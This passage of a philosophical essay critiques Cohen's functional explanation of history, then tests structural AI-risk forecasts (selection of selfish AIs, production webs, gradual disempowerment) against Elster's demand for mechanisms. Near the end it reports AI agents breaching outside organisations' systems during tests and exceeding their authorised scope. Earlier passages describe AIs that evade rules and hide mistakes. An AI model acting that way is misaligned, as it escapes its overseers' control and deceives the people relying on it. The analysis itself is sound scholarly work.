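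His arithmetic also raises a problem for the compatibility claim. If nine centuries in ten pass without an advance under good relations, people cannot conclude from a century of stagnation that the relations are bad. Even a thousand years without an advance would occur by chance about one time in three. This strengthens Van Parijs's doubt that people would find slow growth intolerable, at least over the long period the example describes. Under capitalism, however, people notice a decade of stagnation.

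Wright also grants that stagnation might last forever under some relations of production, because nothing ensures that a class able to overthrow them will appear. He still finds the weak theory a fairly compelling account of the path to capitalism. But without a general argument that relations of production always end up blocking growth, he says, Marxists have no credible theory that capitalism must end, and only a sketch of what might follow it.

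### What counts as doing better?

G. A. Cohen's later account of fettering, which Joshua Cohen examines in detail, compares the levels of output that different relations would produce, so it covers poor use of the productive forces as well as their slow development. A socialist can then say that capitalism is a fetter even though it invents faster than any other system, because it leaves people poor and overworked when they need not be. But such a society may have a very high gross national product, so G. A. Cohen suggested, without quite adopting the idea, that we might measure output by the standard of living, or by how good a way of life it makes possible.

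Joshua Cohen asks how anyone would apply this measure. If a man works longer hours for more pay, has his standard of living risen? We cannot just ask him, because the theory does not let people's preferences settle the question. It is also unclear how to add up the lives of people who gain and people who lose. An invented village with one landlord family and nine peasant families shows how much depends on this:

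| Relations of production | Landlord's standard of living | Each peasant family's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serfdom (at present) | 100 | 10 | 190 |
| Large farm with hired labour | 150 | 8 | 222 |
| Family farms | 20 | 15 | 155 |

Serfdom is a fetter whether we go by the total or by the worst-off, but hired labour should replace it on the first measure and family farms on the second. Economists often use a more cautious test, on which one arrangement is better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. By that test serfdom is not a fetter. So whether the landlord drives out his serfs, the serfs drive out their landlord, or nothing happens, the outcome confirms the theory on one of the three measures.

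Joshua Cohen sees a problem with each choice. The cautious test leaves too much unexplained. Using the total makes the theory less plausible, and it would be bad news for most people if history favoured whatever raised the total. He doubts the reply that the great changes, such as the rise of capitalism, were improvements on any reasonable measure. One possible reason, illustrated in the table, is that peasants who lost their land to large farms could be worse off for generations while output rose.

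### Restricted historical materialism

Cohen also narrowed what the theory has to explain. After 1978, Wolff reports, he came to think that Marxists had neglected people's need to identify with groups smaller than the whole of society, and so had been too dismissive of religion and nationalism. He distinguished inclusive historical materialism, which seeks economic explanations for as much of social life as possible, from a restricted version, which explains non-economic institutions only in the respects that matter to the economy. He adopted the restricted version.

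No Marxist ever thought the economy explained why the Church of England's creed has 39 articles and not 38, but it is hard to say which features of a religion are important enough for the theory to explain. Believers might care intensely about the number. In Wright's statement of the restricted version, the test is whether a feature helps to stabilise the relations of production, however much it matters to anyone. The number of articles presumably does not, so the theory is not meant to explain it.

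This greatly reduces the demand for mechanisms, since nobody has to find a feedback loop for the number of articles. It also lets Wright combine the theory with independent accounts of gender, race and nationality. But the theory can still be false. Max Weber argued that Calvinism helped create capitalism, because anxious believers took success in business as a sign that God had saved them. If he was right, and the doctrine came only from disputes within Christianity, then a religious change had large economic effects, but those effects don't explain why it happened, and restricted historical materialism fails.

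According to the University of Wisconsin notes, Cohen's answer relies on studies of Calvin's sermons. Predestination and hard work were not prominent in the early sermons but became so over years of preaching to the merchants and craftsmen of Geneva, perhaps because those themes appealed to people who were building a capitalist economy. Calvin would then be a real counterpart of the invented preacher in the trading town, provided that his listeners liked these themes more because of their trade than because of their fear of hell.

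### Roman slaves and Russian villages

Joshua Cohen considers a defender of the theory who keeps only the claim that productive power tends to grow and that no social arrangement can stop this growth for good. He calls this position minimalism. Restricted historical materialism still holds that economic relations change only when growth requires it, whereas under minimalism growth has to explain only those changes in economic relations that affect growth. G. A. Cohen never said he accepted minimalism, but Joshua Cohen thinks he comes close when he treats the differences among pre-capitalist class societies as mere nuances.

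One of these nuances is the end of Roman slavery. In the late Empire, estates came to rely on the colonate, a system of tenants bound to the soil, where they had earlier used gangs of slaves. It seems unlikely that the change occurred because serfdom suited the productive forces better. If it made no difference to growth, a minimalist can accept any explanation of it, including the spread of Christianity or of Stoic philosophy. Yet G. A. Cohen cared about history partly because he wanted to know how exploitation, unfreedom and indignity might end. For a slave, becoming a serf was surely progress, and the theory would be silent about why it happened. (For the free peasants who sank into serfdom at the same time, it was a loss.)

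Joshua Cohen concedes that a theory may leave things out. A linguist can think poetry important and still exclude it from a theory of language. But Marx's theory was supposed to give people grounds for hope about the things that minimalism leaves out. Wright suggested to Joshua Cohen that most changes of great cultural importance also affect either growth or the stability of economic relations, so the theory would cover them. That could be true, but someone would have to show it case by case, and the end of Roman slavery is one of the cases where it looks doubtful.

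The rise of capitalism is a harder case for the theory, because capitalism certainly affected growth. In the 1978 book, Cohen held that a certain level of productive power requires capitalism, whatever kind of society came before. Two letters that Marx wrote about Russia late in life suggest that he did not hold this view. In them he denied that *Capital* contained a general theory of the path every people must follow, and he limited his account of how capitalism arose to western Europe.

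Joshua Cohen reconstructs the reasoning as follows. At some point, further growth requires larger units of production, in which people pool their land, tools and labour. They could do this by agreement, under compulsion, or because they have no other way to live. In England most producers were peasants who each controlled a small plot, so the realistic path to large-scale production was for them to lose their land and work together as hired workers on somebody else's. In Russia the village commune already held land in common, so peasants could in principle have moved to large-scale farming without first losing their land, and therefore without capitalism.

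Marx's reasoning seems to have rested on property as well as on Russia's ability to borrow machinery that western capitalism had developed. Joshua Cohen points out that Marx wrote three drafts of the second letter in 1881 and began each with the point about property. Marx wrote that in the west one form of private property had turned into another, whereas Russia would first have had to turn common property into private property.

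The weakest step in the argument is the claim that English peasants could not have pooled their plots voluntarily. Joshua Cohen admits that this claim needs a defence, but he does not give one. Russian history also did not bear out Marx's hopes for the peasant commune, and Lenin argued in 1899 that the communal peasants were already becoming the foundation of a Russian capitalism. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that earlier property relations affect which path a country takes, and Brenner's comparison of England with France independently supports that claim.

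If it is right, the level of the productive forces explains at most why some large-scale system replaced small farming. It does not explain why that system was capitalism, because that depended on who had owned what beforehand. A minimalist can accept this and explain the rest by English politics, Roman law, Italian banking or the sale of the monasteries' lands. Joshua Cohen replies that these other causes then explain most of the outcome, and that the possible large-scale systems would have differed greatly in how much freedom and dignity they gave people. He even doubts that the English case needs a general tendency to growth. Competition among small owners may have developed the productive forces until small ownership no longer suited them, so that the old relations themselves caused the growth that led to their replacement.

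He concludes that the revised theory explains little and offers only weak support for optimism. I find this convincing as a judgement on minimalism. The minimal claim also needs a mechanism. Something must remove any arrangement that would block growth permanently, and Levine and Wright's example of a stagnant China, even if it describes only a possible society, shows that nobody has said what would do so.

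### Where Cohen ended

Wolff reports that Cohen was sure the theory was correct while he was writing the 1978 book. Afterwards Cohen did not come to believe it was false, but he no longer knew how to tell whether it was true. This doubt is close to Elster's complaint about functional explanations in general.

In the introduction to the 2000 edition, Cohen also moved some way towards Elster on explanation. Spectre's *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* (2023) quotes him as saying there that a claim that capitalism must give way to socialism does not yet show how individuals' behaviour leads to that result, and that individuals are "where the action is". He did not withdraw his view that someone can know that a benefit explains something without knowing how it does so. But he now described the search for the smaller-scale process as part of what made his Marxism analytical.

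By then Cohen had turned to the philosophy of equality and justice, the focus of his later career. Marcus Roberts, in *Analytical Marxism – an ex-paradigm?*, quotes his 1995 remark that Marxism's "shell is cracked and crumbling". The shell was its factual theory of history and capitalism, which had protected a set of values. As long as Marxists expected abundance and a victorious working class, they had little need to argue that socialism was just, but Cohen no longer expected either.

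### Recent defences

Burgis's 2022 Jacobin article defends Cohen's functional explanation with a story that Cohen told in his 1978 book and called somewhat naive. A poor community of equals lives beside a river. Someone suggests treadmills to raise water onto the fields, and everybody agrees that they would help. Nobody volunteers to tread, so the community chooses treaders by lot. The work is so unpleasant that the treaders need supervisors, and plenty of people are willing to supervise. The equals have become supervisors, farmers and treaders, and their relations have changed because the new ones made productive progress possible.

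The mechanism here is clear. Elster would call it intentional, though nobody set out to create a class society. The story is also an easy case, because it starts without a ruling class that would lose from the change. Burgis also appeals to Cohen's Darwinian account of large factories. He admits that "fettering" is imprecise, and asks whether a new system must be better for growth than every alternative or only better than the system it replaces. Wright's two claims answer that question, but with the drawback that Chibber describes.

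Spectre replied that Cohen still names no cause. People may have had a reason to want more efficient production and may also have adopted capitalism, but it does not follow that they adopted it for that reason. A woman who takes a better-paid job in Los Angeles may have gone for the climate, and most people never apply for the better-paid jobs they know about. This is a sound objection to any argument that moves directly from what is rational to what happened. Spectre goes too far in adding that Cohen in effect treats history as the work of one giant rational individual, because the small factories close without any such individual.

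The point about motives has less force against the compatibility claim, because peasants can abandon relations they find intolerable without caring about growth. But a defender of the claim has to show, in each case, that the hardship the peasants wanted to escape came from relations that were holding production back, and not from a bad harvest, a war or an unusually greedy lord.

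## Do arguments about structural AI risk need a mechanism too?

Marx's theory is mostly about changes that have already happened, but some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) make arguments of a similar form about changes they fear. They expect firms, armies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, because those that do will outdo their rivals, until people no longer control the institutions they live under. On these accounts, this could happen without anyone wanting it. Elster's question applies to these arguments too: by what steps would the advantage of handing over decisions lead to the loss of control?

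Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, write that people usually divide AI risks into misuse, such as faking a video to disrupt an election, and accidents, such as a self-driving car crash. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose also looking at how AI changes the incentives and surroundings in which people act, and at how existing incentives shape the way people build and use AI. Structural AI risk is risk that arises from these interactions rather than from a single accident or misuse. Their historical example is the European railways before 1914. On one view, the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause the First World War, even though the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them.

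They compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Unlike avalanches, though, their own examples involve people acting for reasons. When an Uber test car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Elster would accept this explanation, because the market and the threat to their jobs gave the engineers reasons, and we can follow the steps from those reasons to the crash.

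The same holds for the paper's main forecast. If AI helps one state to find another's missiles and submarines, the other state has a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. This may never happen, but we know what the process would be.

### Three longer forecasts

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, because they will differ in their goals and abilities, developers will base new ones on old ones, and users will adopt some more widely than others. He expects selection to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend anything. For example, if one company forbids its AI to break the law and a less responsible rival tells its AI only not to get caught, the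 rival's AI has more options, so he expects it to do better. Even if some developers build AIs that put people first, he thinks AIs with fewer constraints will displace them.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story in which software that can manage staff spreads through every industry, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, and regulators lose track of what they are doing. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but in the end the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. The story ends the same way in two other versions. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In the other, the banks automate themselves, whereas in the original the companies stop using them.

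He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to run its course whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Anyone who stops to look in a shop window catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. In his account, the pressure to produce more cheaply than their rivals keeps the companies on course, and he calls this pressure a control loop.

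Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the economy, culture and the state have served people partly because these systems could not run without human participation. Employers needed workers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and customs needed people to keep them up. As AI takes over this work, voting and consumer choice lose some of their force, and the systems also lose an unwritten incentive to serve people. Because economic power influences politics and culture, a loss of influence in one area makes losses in the others more likely. They think people could permanently lose their influence without any sudden seizure of power.

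### Foresight, selection and need

These forecasts combine claims that need different kinds of support:

| Claim | How the benefit is supposed to work | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Managers use AI because they expect it to save money | Through the managers' foresight | What the managers expected, and whether they would have acted otherwise without the expected saving |
| Firms that delegate more to AI replace firms that delegate less | Through selection | That delegation itself decides which firms survive or get copied |
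| The economy will shed people because it no longer needs them | Nobody has said | A path from the benefit to what particular people do |

The claim about managers is an ordinary intentional explanation, and it may account for much of what the forecasts predict. Hendrycks describes a firm that carefully checks an AI's work at first, finds nothing to correct for months, and then stops checking because checking costs money. No rival has to go bankrupt for this to happen, and a monopoly might do the same.

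*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) sets out the steps of a loop of this sort. Institutions treat human judgement as a costly delay and work around it. People then get less practice and lose standing, so their judgement gets worse, which gives institutions more reason to work around it. This is a feedback loop without a functional explanation, because the damage to people's skills sustains the practice. Researchers could also check for this loop. A hospital that lets software read its scans, for example, could ask its doctors to read a sample unaided each month and see whether they miss more than they used to. The test would also keep the doctors in practice, which would weaken the loop it was meant to measure.

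*The Veto Variable* (2026) goes further by leaving out competition. It describes a single AI agent that aims correctly at human welfare and still finds it rational to leave people with a right of veto that has no effect. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, by contrast, the cause is competition among many systems. Because both arguments reach the same outcome, *The Veto Variable* concludes that the outcome deserves more attention than any one route to it. That is sound advice for someone designing safeguards, but imagining two routes does not show that either is possible, so someone still has to examine each of them.

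Elster's objection applies fully to the third claim in the table. He said that capital has no eyes or hands, and an economy likewise cannot notice that it has no use for people. When someone says that the economy will shed people, we have to ask who does what. An employer may dismiss a clerk to save on wages, and a farmer may sell a field to a company that wants to build a data centre there. Neither is trying to get rid of people, and the total effect of a million such decisions is a by-product, like the cheaper shirts in Elster's example.

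These forecasters mostly know this. Critch does not treat his processes as agents, and he puts "care" in quotation marks when he writes that competitive pressure does not "care" which jobs software takes over first. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised him on the concept, says it refers to processes in which we learn more from people's roles in a market than from the choices of any particular firm. Gilbert would ask whether there are monopolies, whether regulators serve the firms they regulate, and whether workers have unions. Elster could accept an explanation based on roles if the roles give the people in them reasons to act as they do.

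### What would selection favour?

Many of the strongest claims in these forecasts are about selection, so they have to meet the conditions for a selection mechanism given earlier. The forecasts meet the retention condition best, because a company can copy software exactly, while a bakery cannot copy everything that makes its rival's bread sell. Hendrycks also has a good answer on speed, which is that developers could run through many generations of AI in a day.

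The result depends on who does the selecting, however. If a laboratory tests a thousand versions of a program in an afternoon and keeps the best, its tests have selected that version before the market has had any effect. A thousand generations inside the laboratory bring the program closer to what the engineers were testing for, which may or may not be selfish behavior.

Lewontin's conditions therefore show that some variants will spread, but not which ones. Boudry and Friederich make this their main objection to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. They grant that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it. They compare AI to domesticated animals. Breeders kept the sheepdogs that herded sheep and got rid of those that ate them, and people who buy AI systems may likewise prefer docile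 and obedient ones. Even a ruthless market might then produce obedient AIs.

The best reply comes from Hendrycks's remark that a product can spread because it is useful or only because it appears useful. A shepherd soon finds out if his dog eats sheep, but a company may not find out for years that its AI accountant hides mistakes. Until then, a dishonest AI's accounts may look better than an honest one's. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how well buyers can judge what they are buying, which depends on the particular market and tests.

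Whether competition favours an AI that obeys the rules or one that only avoids getting caught depends partly on the fine. Suppose that a firm saves £100,000 a year by breaking a rule, and that inspectors catch one rule-breaker in ten each year. If the fine is £500,000, breaking the rule costs £50,000 a year on average, so the firm gains by it. If the fine is £2 million, the average cost is £200,000, and the law-abiding firm does better. Even then, rule-breaking may spread for a while if firms copy whoever did best last year, because nine rule-breakers in ten escape each year and look more successful than their honest rivals.

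Hendrycks's argument is more qualified than his title. He writes that selection may become a dominant force and that global coordination could prevent it, and he discusses regulation and other remedies.

Boudry takes the argument from natural selection seriously despite this criticism. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he compares it with the more familiar argument that an AI with almost any goal will try to preserve itself and gain power because doing so helps it reach that goal. He thinks the familiar argument rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motives are related, whereas natural selection is known to produce selfish creatures and works in software as well as in living things. This comparison is a reason to state a mechanism. But a mechanism that works in one place may be weak or absent in another, as Elster said of the step from biology to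 society.

#### How much does human control cost?

If keeping people in charge costs a firm very little, selection against it will be slow. Suppose that firms run entirely by AI grow by 10 per cent a year, that firms with people in charge grow more slowly, and that each group starts with half the economy. The table shows how long it takes for the second group's share to fall to a tenth:

| Yearly growth with people in charge | Time for their share to fall from 50% to 10% |
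|---|---|
| 9.9% | about 2,400 years |
| 9% | about 240 years |
| 5% | about 47 years |
| 0% | about 23 years |

Some critics of the Production Web, as Critch calls his network of companies, expect something like the top row. Looking after people would take a tiny share of a very rich economy's output, so the firms that did it would hardly notice. Defenders reply that small advantages add up and that firms copy their rivals long before they are driven out of business. The disadvantage may also grow. A manager who takes a day to approve a decision hardly slows the firm when the decision takes a month to prepare, but slows it a great deal when competitors decide in a second. Nobody yet knows which row is closest to the truth, and the answer will probably differ between a hospital and a trading desk.

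The results in the table also depend on no one interfering. A tax of a few per cent on the faster firms, paid to the slower ones, would cancel the difference in the first two rows. Governments may not want to impose that tax if they are competing with one another. The argument would then be about competition between states, where there are far fewer competitors and much of the outcome depends on what a few governments agree.

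### Did institutions serve people because they needed them?

The central premise of Kulveit and colleagues is the historical claim that schools, courts and elections serve ordinary people because rulers and employers needed those people's work. This explains the institutions by their benefit to rulers and employers, which is the kind of explanation Elster attacked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to identify a feedback loop through which that benefit kept the institutions serving ordinary people.

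*Gradual Disempowerment* does suggest some mechanisms. A government that neglects its people collects less tax, has a weaker army and finds it harder to get people to obey. States that live on oil or other natural resources need less from their citizens and often treat them worse. A custom that ruins the people who follow it loses its followers. These mechanisms are plausible, and some of them work through the people in power, who can see that they need money and soldiers. A reader commenting on the paper on the forum LessWrong still wanted more concrete scenarios and more evidence, while granting that the passage on resource-rich states supplies some.

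Some history fits the premise. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after millions of them had served in the war. But New Zealand let women vote in 1893, when it had no war to fight and no sudden need for their labour. Even where the need for people explains how an institution began, it may not explain why the institution lasted. If the vote survives today because judges enforce it and politicians have grown up with it, it may outlast the need that produced it.

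Norway was a settled democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it stayed one. Countries that build strong institutions before adopting advanced AI may be more like Norway than like states whose governments had oil money from the start. The comparison is only partial, because Norway's government still needs nurses, police officers and taxpayers. Governments also pay large sums to pensioners who will never work again. This is limited evidence that people need not be useful to be looked after, because pensioners can vote and the workers who pay for them expect to grow old themselves.

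The premise is better stated using Pettit's point that a benefit can make a pattern hard to upset. A minister who approves a school budget need not be thinking about tax revenue. But if a government stopped serving its people altogether, workers could strike, citizens could refuse to pay taxes and soldiers could refuse to fire on a crowd. Once machines do the work and the fighting, all of these threats are weaker. This version does not require that any institution arose because rulers needed labour. It also predicts only that institutions will become easier to overturn, not that anyone will overturn them.

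*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models the bargaining side of this argument and proves that, in its model, the gains an AI can make from trading with people fall to zero as the AI stops depending on them. The paper then considers the reply that laws and institutions will protect people anyway. Institutions can protect a weak party by penalizing the strong one for conflict, but the penalty has to stay large compared with what the strong party can produce. If an AI loses 10 units by breaking an agreement and its output is 20, it has good reason to keep the agreement. If its output grows to 10,000 and the penalty stays at 10, it has hardly any. A law that still bound the AI after people had lost all leverage would protect them, but that protection would depend on whether whoever enforced the law cared about people.

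A theorem of this kind can establish what would follow if institutions stopped depending on people, but it cannot establish that this will happen, or that people's leverage is all that has ever kept institutions on their side.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that a state may neglect its citizens when it no longer needs their work, and that power could then pass to a small group of officials, executives and owners of capital. But it finds little argument that those at the top would lose power too, unless their AI systems turned against them. There are only a few dominant countries and leading AI companies, and their leaders would have a reason and the means to keep control.

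This is the question of who benefits, which was already hard to answer for Cohen's theory. Defenders have to answer that competition constrains leaders too. A general who insists on approving each order may lose to one who lets the AI decide. That could happen in a war, but two or three great powers would have very few such contests, and each could see the danger and try to negotiate. The argument that leaders would lose power seems weaker than the argument that citizens would, though both are called disempowerment.

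### Does a forecast owe more than an explanation?

Hendrycks argues that we can predict some features of future AI without knowing how engineers will build it. People predicted eclipses before they understood gravity, he says, and worked out the theory of evolution before they knew about DNA. Critch similarly says his control loop lets us foresee that machines will replace people without knowing in which order. Both make Cohen's point that we can know that something has an effect without knowing how.

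The two analogies support different conclusions. Babylonian astronomers could predict eclipses because they had centuries of records and eclipses recur in a regular cycle. They had a law supported by many instances. There is no comparable record of societies that handed their decisions to machines. Darwin did not know about DNA, but he knew the process of selection and could see that offspring resembled their parents, so he lacked only part of the mechanism. Forecasts about AI cannot appeal to a record, so they have to rest almost entirely on a mechanism. They need a mechanism more than Cohen did, because he could at least point to societies that had changed.

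Arguments about structural AI risk have less to prove than Cohen did in one respect. He claimed that the productive forces do explain the relations of production, whereas a warning needs only a reasonable chance that the process will reach the predicted outcome. People insure their houses without a theory of how the fire will start, and if a loss of control would be permanent, we cannot wait for several instances before believing in it. This is the strongest argument for taking the forecasts seriously now. Elster's objection doesn't refute it, because he showed that a benefit alone doesn't establish an explanation, not that the outcome is unlikely. But if a warning leaves out the mechanism, we cannot tell from it how likely the outcome is or what would prevent it.

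Forecasts also differ from explanations because each step a forecast needs makes the outcome less likely, whereas each step we fill in makes an explanation safer, as Elster held. If a story has four steps and each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 24 per cent chance. Critch's three versions get around this, since the disaster needs only one of them to come true. With three independent stories of this kind, the chance that at least one comes true would be 56 per cent. But all his versions rely on strong competitive pressure. If that is one of the four steps in each, and it either holds for all three stories or fails for all three, the chance falls to about 50 per cent. Weakening the competition, as Critch recommends, would also make all three stories less likely at once.

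In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual scenarios include only positive feedback, in which each harm makes the next more likely. They leave out mechanisms that might slow things down, such as political movements, conflict, and differences between countries in how fast they adopt AI. In his view, the scenarios add society but still treat technology as the driving force. He uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. People act on what they expect, so an expected loss of control may provoke a revolt, a ban or a panic long before machines are capable of taking over. He calls such a break a social singularity.

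This is a fair criticism of any scenario in which society drifts towards disaster while everyone looks on. But naming a process that could resist the drift is no more informative than naming one that could drive it, until somebody estimates which is stronger. Jedlička says his historical comparisons mainly suggest possibilities and widen the range of futures we consider, which is not enough to support his conclusion that the gradual scenarios are rather unlikely. Strikes and riots did not stop the spread of factory machinery in nineteenth-century England, although they and the politics that followed changed the laws about working hours.

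### What did the events of 2026 show?

In August 2026 McKinsey reported that 40 per cent of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The first figure covers only large firms, so the two aren't directly comparable if the second covers firms of every size.

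If the samples do match, adoption rose by 13 percentage points while the share of firms that saw any difference in their profits did not grow. Profit therefore probably did not select the new adopters. Managers may have expected savings that had not yet arrived, or they may have copied their competitors, and those motives would explain their decisions. This is some evidence against the claim that delegating firms are already displacing the rest, but weaker evidence about the future, because a new technology often costs money before it saves any. A direct test of selection would have to follow the same firms for several years and compare survival between those that delegated a lot and similar firms that did not.

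*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, states the selection claim as a conditional. It predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems working alone. If such teams outdo people working without AI, and if their work expresses different values from those their human members would have expressed, then important work may drift away from human values. Selection would favour efficiency, and the change in values would be a side effect. Rising adoption is not evidence for either condition.

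The AI companies' own conduct bears more closely on the forecasts. In February 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading developers, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective would lead us to expect this, since fear of losing ground gave the company a reason to loosen a commitment. But no careful company had gone out of business, so the episode is an example of foresight rather than selection. A company may also cite its rivals to justify something it wanted to do anyway. To rule that out, we would want to know whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge if its rivals had been further behind.

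A few months later the opposite happened. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. At the end of September the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

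These pauses are evidence against any forecast in which competition always keeps a company from stopping. They are also a case of the negative feedback that Jedlička found missing, because harm led to caution. We can't tell from them whether caution is stable. Two leading companies paused at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other, and a pause of a few weeks sets a company back far less than one of a year. It would be more useful to know whether a company that stopped alone for a long time lost customers and engineers, and whether it then became unwilling to stop again.

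The pauses were responses to incidents in which AI agents did something that nobody had authorised, investigators could describe it, and outsiders complained. If a ministry slowly stops overruling its software, there may be no such incident. Van Parijs's doubt that people would react to slow growth applies here too. The events of 2026 suggest that companies can respond to a noticeable incident, but *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about changes that would not produce one.
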